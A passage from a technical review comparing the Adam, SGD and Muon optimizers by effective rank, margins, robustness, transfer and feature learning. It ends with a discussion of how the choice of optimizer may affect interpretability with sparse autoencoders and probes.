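|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Adam | 11.12 | 86.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Muon | 16.00 | 82.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million parameters | Adam | 28.34 | 74.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million parameters | Muon | 29.67 | 73.3% |
| ViT-S, 22 million parameters | Adam | 1.86 | 96.4% |
| ViT-S, 22 million parameters | SGD | 3.39 | 92.0% |
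| ViT-S, 22 million parameters | Muon | 6.88 | 89.0% |

The effective rank of representations trained with Muon was 44% higher than with Adam in the smaller language model, but only 5% higher in the larger one, which had a single run per optimizer. It is therefore unclear whether the difference would persist in much larger models. The ViT-S values are not comparable with the others because they were calculated from activations averaged over all images in a class.

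SGD and Muon both make rotation-equivariant updates, but the effective ranks they produce in ViT-S differ by a factor of two, so equivariance alone cannot explain the difference.

A higher effective rank also does not necessarily mean that a model has more features. The formula does not subtract the average activation, so a large constant offset counts as a dominant direction. If one of 768 directions holds 90% of the total and the others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 2.7. If the dominant direction's share falls to 80%, the effective rank rises to 6.2, even though the others still share the rest equally. Muon could therefore raise effective rank just by shrinking such an offset.

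Some evidence from other networks supports this. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher effective rank with Muon than with Adam at every layer of a network that classifies 3D shapes, and about twice as high at the last layer. Several studies report a similar pattern in weight matrices. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found more even singular values with Muon from the start of training, averaged over ten random seeds. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), the attention matrices of a 124-million-parameter language model had a spectral entropy (the logarithm of an effective rank) about 0.38 higher with Muon than with AdamW.

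### Margins, robustness and transfer

Ruan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to reproduce the model's final logits. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other. Muon gave the largest margins in most layers of ViT-S and the smaller GPT-2. At the last layer of ViT-S, where they used the model's own output head instead of a probe, the margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. In GPT-2 Medium, the average margins were almost equal, −3.04 with Muon and −3.07 with Adam. These averages are negative because the correct next token often isn't the top-scoring one among 50,257.

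A larger margin does not necessarily mean that a model separates the answers better, because doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing which answer has the highest logit. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the margins come from corrupted or clean data.

The robustness tests used images with noise, blur and similar damage, and text with artificial typos. To test transfer, the researchers froze the vision models and trained a linear classifier on each of four new datasets. They fine-tuned all the weights of the language models on three instruction datasets. The table shows average robustness and one transfer result for each type of model.

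| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged images | 28.49% | 31.85% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged images | 54.12% | 49.22% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typos | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on text with typos | 33.64 | – | 31.92 |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on car models after transfer | 49.24% | 52.48% | 52.96% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models after transfer | 44.75% | 40.37% | 46.43% |
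| GPT-2, perplexity after fine-tuning on Alpaca | 16.25 | – | 15.12 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity after fine-tuning on Alpaca | 12.53 | – | 12.23 |

Muon had the best average in every test, including the transfer tests not shown here, but its lead was often small. On ResNet-18, it was barely ahead of SGD.

The fine-tuning comparison may understate Muon's advantage, because the researchers fine-tuned all the language models with Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that models reached worse perplexity when they were fine-tuned with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining.

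However, Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same training budget, and a model that predicts clean text better should also do better on text with typos. The robustness results give perplexity only for corrupted text, so they do not show how much of the gain is due to better prediction in general.

### A model with groups of classes

Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon gives larger margins and higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss in a simple classification problem. The classes form m groups of n related classes, such as breeds of dog. Each input has a component of strength a shared by its group and a component of strength b unique to its class. The classifier is linear, its weights start at zero, and it is trained with idealized versions of the optimizers, without momentum.

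The classifier's outputs then have two kinds of singular directions, those that separate groups and those that separate classes within a group. The ratio of their singular values is

√(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam.

With a = b and 100 groups of 100 classes, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. The directions between groups account for about half of the total squared size under Muon and 99% under Adam. The effective rank is about 1,960 under Muon and 109 under Adam.

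In the proof, each feature lies along its own input coordinate. According to the paper, the analysis of Muon also holds for features along any orthonormal directions. The paper does not extend this to Adam, whose steps depend on the coordinate axes. Some of Adam's disadvantage in this model may therefore come from the orientation of the features.

### Two features in the same images

The optimizer can also change the relative strength of two features learned from the same data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, begin with a two-layer linear network that starts near zero and learns several components of different strengths s. Gradient descent learns the strongest first and takes time proportional to 1/s for each. Under a simplified Muon, all components grow together, so that component k has size

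min(t², sₖ)

at time t. With strengths 4 and 1, both components have grown to 1 at time 1. The weaker one is then complete, while the stronger one needs until time 2.

To test whether nonlinear networks behave similarly, the researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the training images by either the digit's shape or the pixel. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit and recorded whether a small convolutional network classified the image by the shape or the pixel.

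The network relied mostly on the digit's shape after training with SGD, and more on the pixel after training with Muon. When tested on digits without the pixel, the SGD-trained network did better if the pixel had been faint in training, and the Muon-trained network did better if it had been bright. This fits the theory, since SGD favors whichever feature is stronger.

The most important result for interpretability is that a linear probe on the last hidden layer could decode both the shape and the pixel perfectly in both networks. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show which feature each network relied on.

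This experiment mainly compares Muon with SGD. Adam also lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn strong components first, and it too could do worse than SGD on digits without the pixel. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of replacing Adam with Muon.

Another of their experiments shows that a higher effective rank can be a bad sign. A linear network had to translate seven input formats into seven output formats through a common hidden layer, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, the hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which was all the task needed, and the network handled the unseen combinations. With simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher, and the network had memorized the combinations it had seen. Higher effective rank accompanied a failure to find the common structure here, whereas Ruan and colleagues interpret it as a sign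 of richer features.

Muon may also change how many attention heads a model uses. In a simplified linear attention model with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent used no more heads than necessary, while Muon used all 20. If this happened in language models, researchers would have to examine more heads to explain the same behavior. In a related experiment on a small softmax transformer, SGD generalized to an unseen counting pattern and Muon did not, but SGD also failed when Dragutinović and colleagues added LayerNorm or MLPs, or switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

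### Why Muon can also find low-rank solutions

These findings seem to conflict with Singh's matrix-sensing results, in which Muon recovered a hidden rank-3 matrix almost perfectly and Adam did not. But equivariance does not determine how an optimizer treats strong and weak directions. Gradient descent and Muon are both equivariant, but gradient descent gives a direction with gradient strength σ an update of size ησ, while Muon gives every direction an update of size η. Singh also tested another equivariant method, which flattened the singular values in a different way, and it recovered the matrix less well than Adam.

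Which treatment works better depends on the data. Singh added a weak component, spread over many directions, to the rank-3 matrix. Muon recovered the matrix better than gradient descent when this component held less than about 4% of the total squared size, and worse when it held more. Adam was the worst of the three throughout. Language probably has a long tail of weak patterns, so Muon's success on an exactly low-rank matrix does not imply that a language model trained with it will have low-rank activations.

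The two lines of work also measure different objects. Matrix sensing concerns the product of two weight matrices that start near zero, while hidden states depend on the text, the embeddings and every earlier layer. Comparing optimizers by the rank of their weights can even give a different order than comparing them by the rank of their hidden states. In Singh's small transformers, the change in the query-key products during training had an effective rank of 12.3 with SGD and 17.1 with Adam. In the ViT-S models of Ruan and colleagues, the hidden states had a higher effective rank with SGD than with Adam. The tasks differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to infer one rank from the other.

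### What sparse autoencoders and probes might find

No published study appears to have compared SAE quality, feature counts or automated explanation scores between Adam-trained and Muon-trained models, so the predictions below are inferences from the spectra and the digit experiment.

Flatter spectra should make activations harder to compress. A linear method limited to ten directions would miss at least 13.7% of the activations' total squared size in the smaller Adam-trained GPT-2 and 17.3% in the Muon-trained one, averaged over layers. These figures don't apply directly to SAEs, which can use different directions for different tokens. If the pattern carries over, an SAE for the Muon model would need a larger dictionary or more active features per token to reach the same relative error.

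The extra directions could also make individual features easier to recover, because spreading the same features over more directions could reduce their overlap. A higher effective rank does not imply more features, since a model can store many more sparse features than it has dimensions. A fair test would be to train SAEs of several sizes on both models and compare their reconstruction errors and how well they recover known features.

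Dead features might also become rarer with Muon, but only if its higher effective rank comes partly from a smaller average activation.

The digit experiment suggests measuring more than probe accuracy, because two models may use a property to different degrees even when probes for it are equally accurate. A researcher could detect this by removing the property's direction from the activations and measuring how much each model's predictions change.

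The closest existing study of SAEs, *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, varied other training settings. It trained 64 small vision transformers on traffic signs and found that weight decay had the largest influence on how SAEs behaved. Below a weight decay of about 0.01, the SAEs reused the same small set of features, and above it they used a more diverse set. Comparisons of optimizers therefore need to control weight decay. Ruan and colleagues set it to zero for all their language models but tuned it separately for each optimizer in ViT-S, so weight decay may have contributed to the large differences there.

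*Spectral Lens* (2026) found that batch size also changes the spectra of activations, more strongly under Muon than under Adam. A likely reason is that small batches leave more noise in the gradient, and Muon gives noisy directions the same size as informative ones.

### Separating orientation from content

Replacing Adam with Muon can change both the features a model learns and their orientation relative to the coordinates. If single coordinates were harder to interpret in the Muon model, either change could be responsible.

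Comparing a model's native activations with rotated copies measures their orientation, because both contain the same information. This test does not show why two models differ, which requires training runs that change one property at a time. A useful control is Adam with separate fixed rotations around each layer, as in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues. It keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but removes the common axes that the layers would still have under a single shared rotation.

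The Outlier-Safe models of Park and colleagues provide further controls, because Muon leaves strong outliers without the architectural changes and almost none with them.

| Comparison | Alignment with the axes | Optimizer for hidden matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam and Adam with separate rotations | strong in one, weak in the other | the same |
| Adam with separate rotations and the full Outlier-Safe recipe | weak in both | different |
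| Ordinary Adam and Muon without the architectural changes | strong in both | different |
| Muon without the architectural changes and the full Outlier-Safe recipe | strong in one, weak in the other | the same |

None of these comparisons is perfect. Separate rotations change training, so they may change what the model learns, and the full Outlier-Safe recipe changes the architecture. Effective rank and probe accuracy can help identify the cause. If both are the same for ordinary Adam and Adam with separate rotations, but single coordinates track known properties less well with the rotations, the likely cause is the loss of common axes. If effective rank is higher in the Muon model that still has strong outliers than in the Adam model, the change of orientation cannot explain the difference.

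Researchers should also compare the models at equal loss, using earlier checkpoints from the faster run. Otherwise, a difference in features may only mean that one model has learned more.
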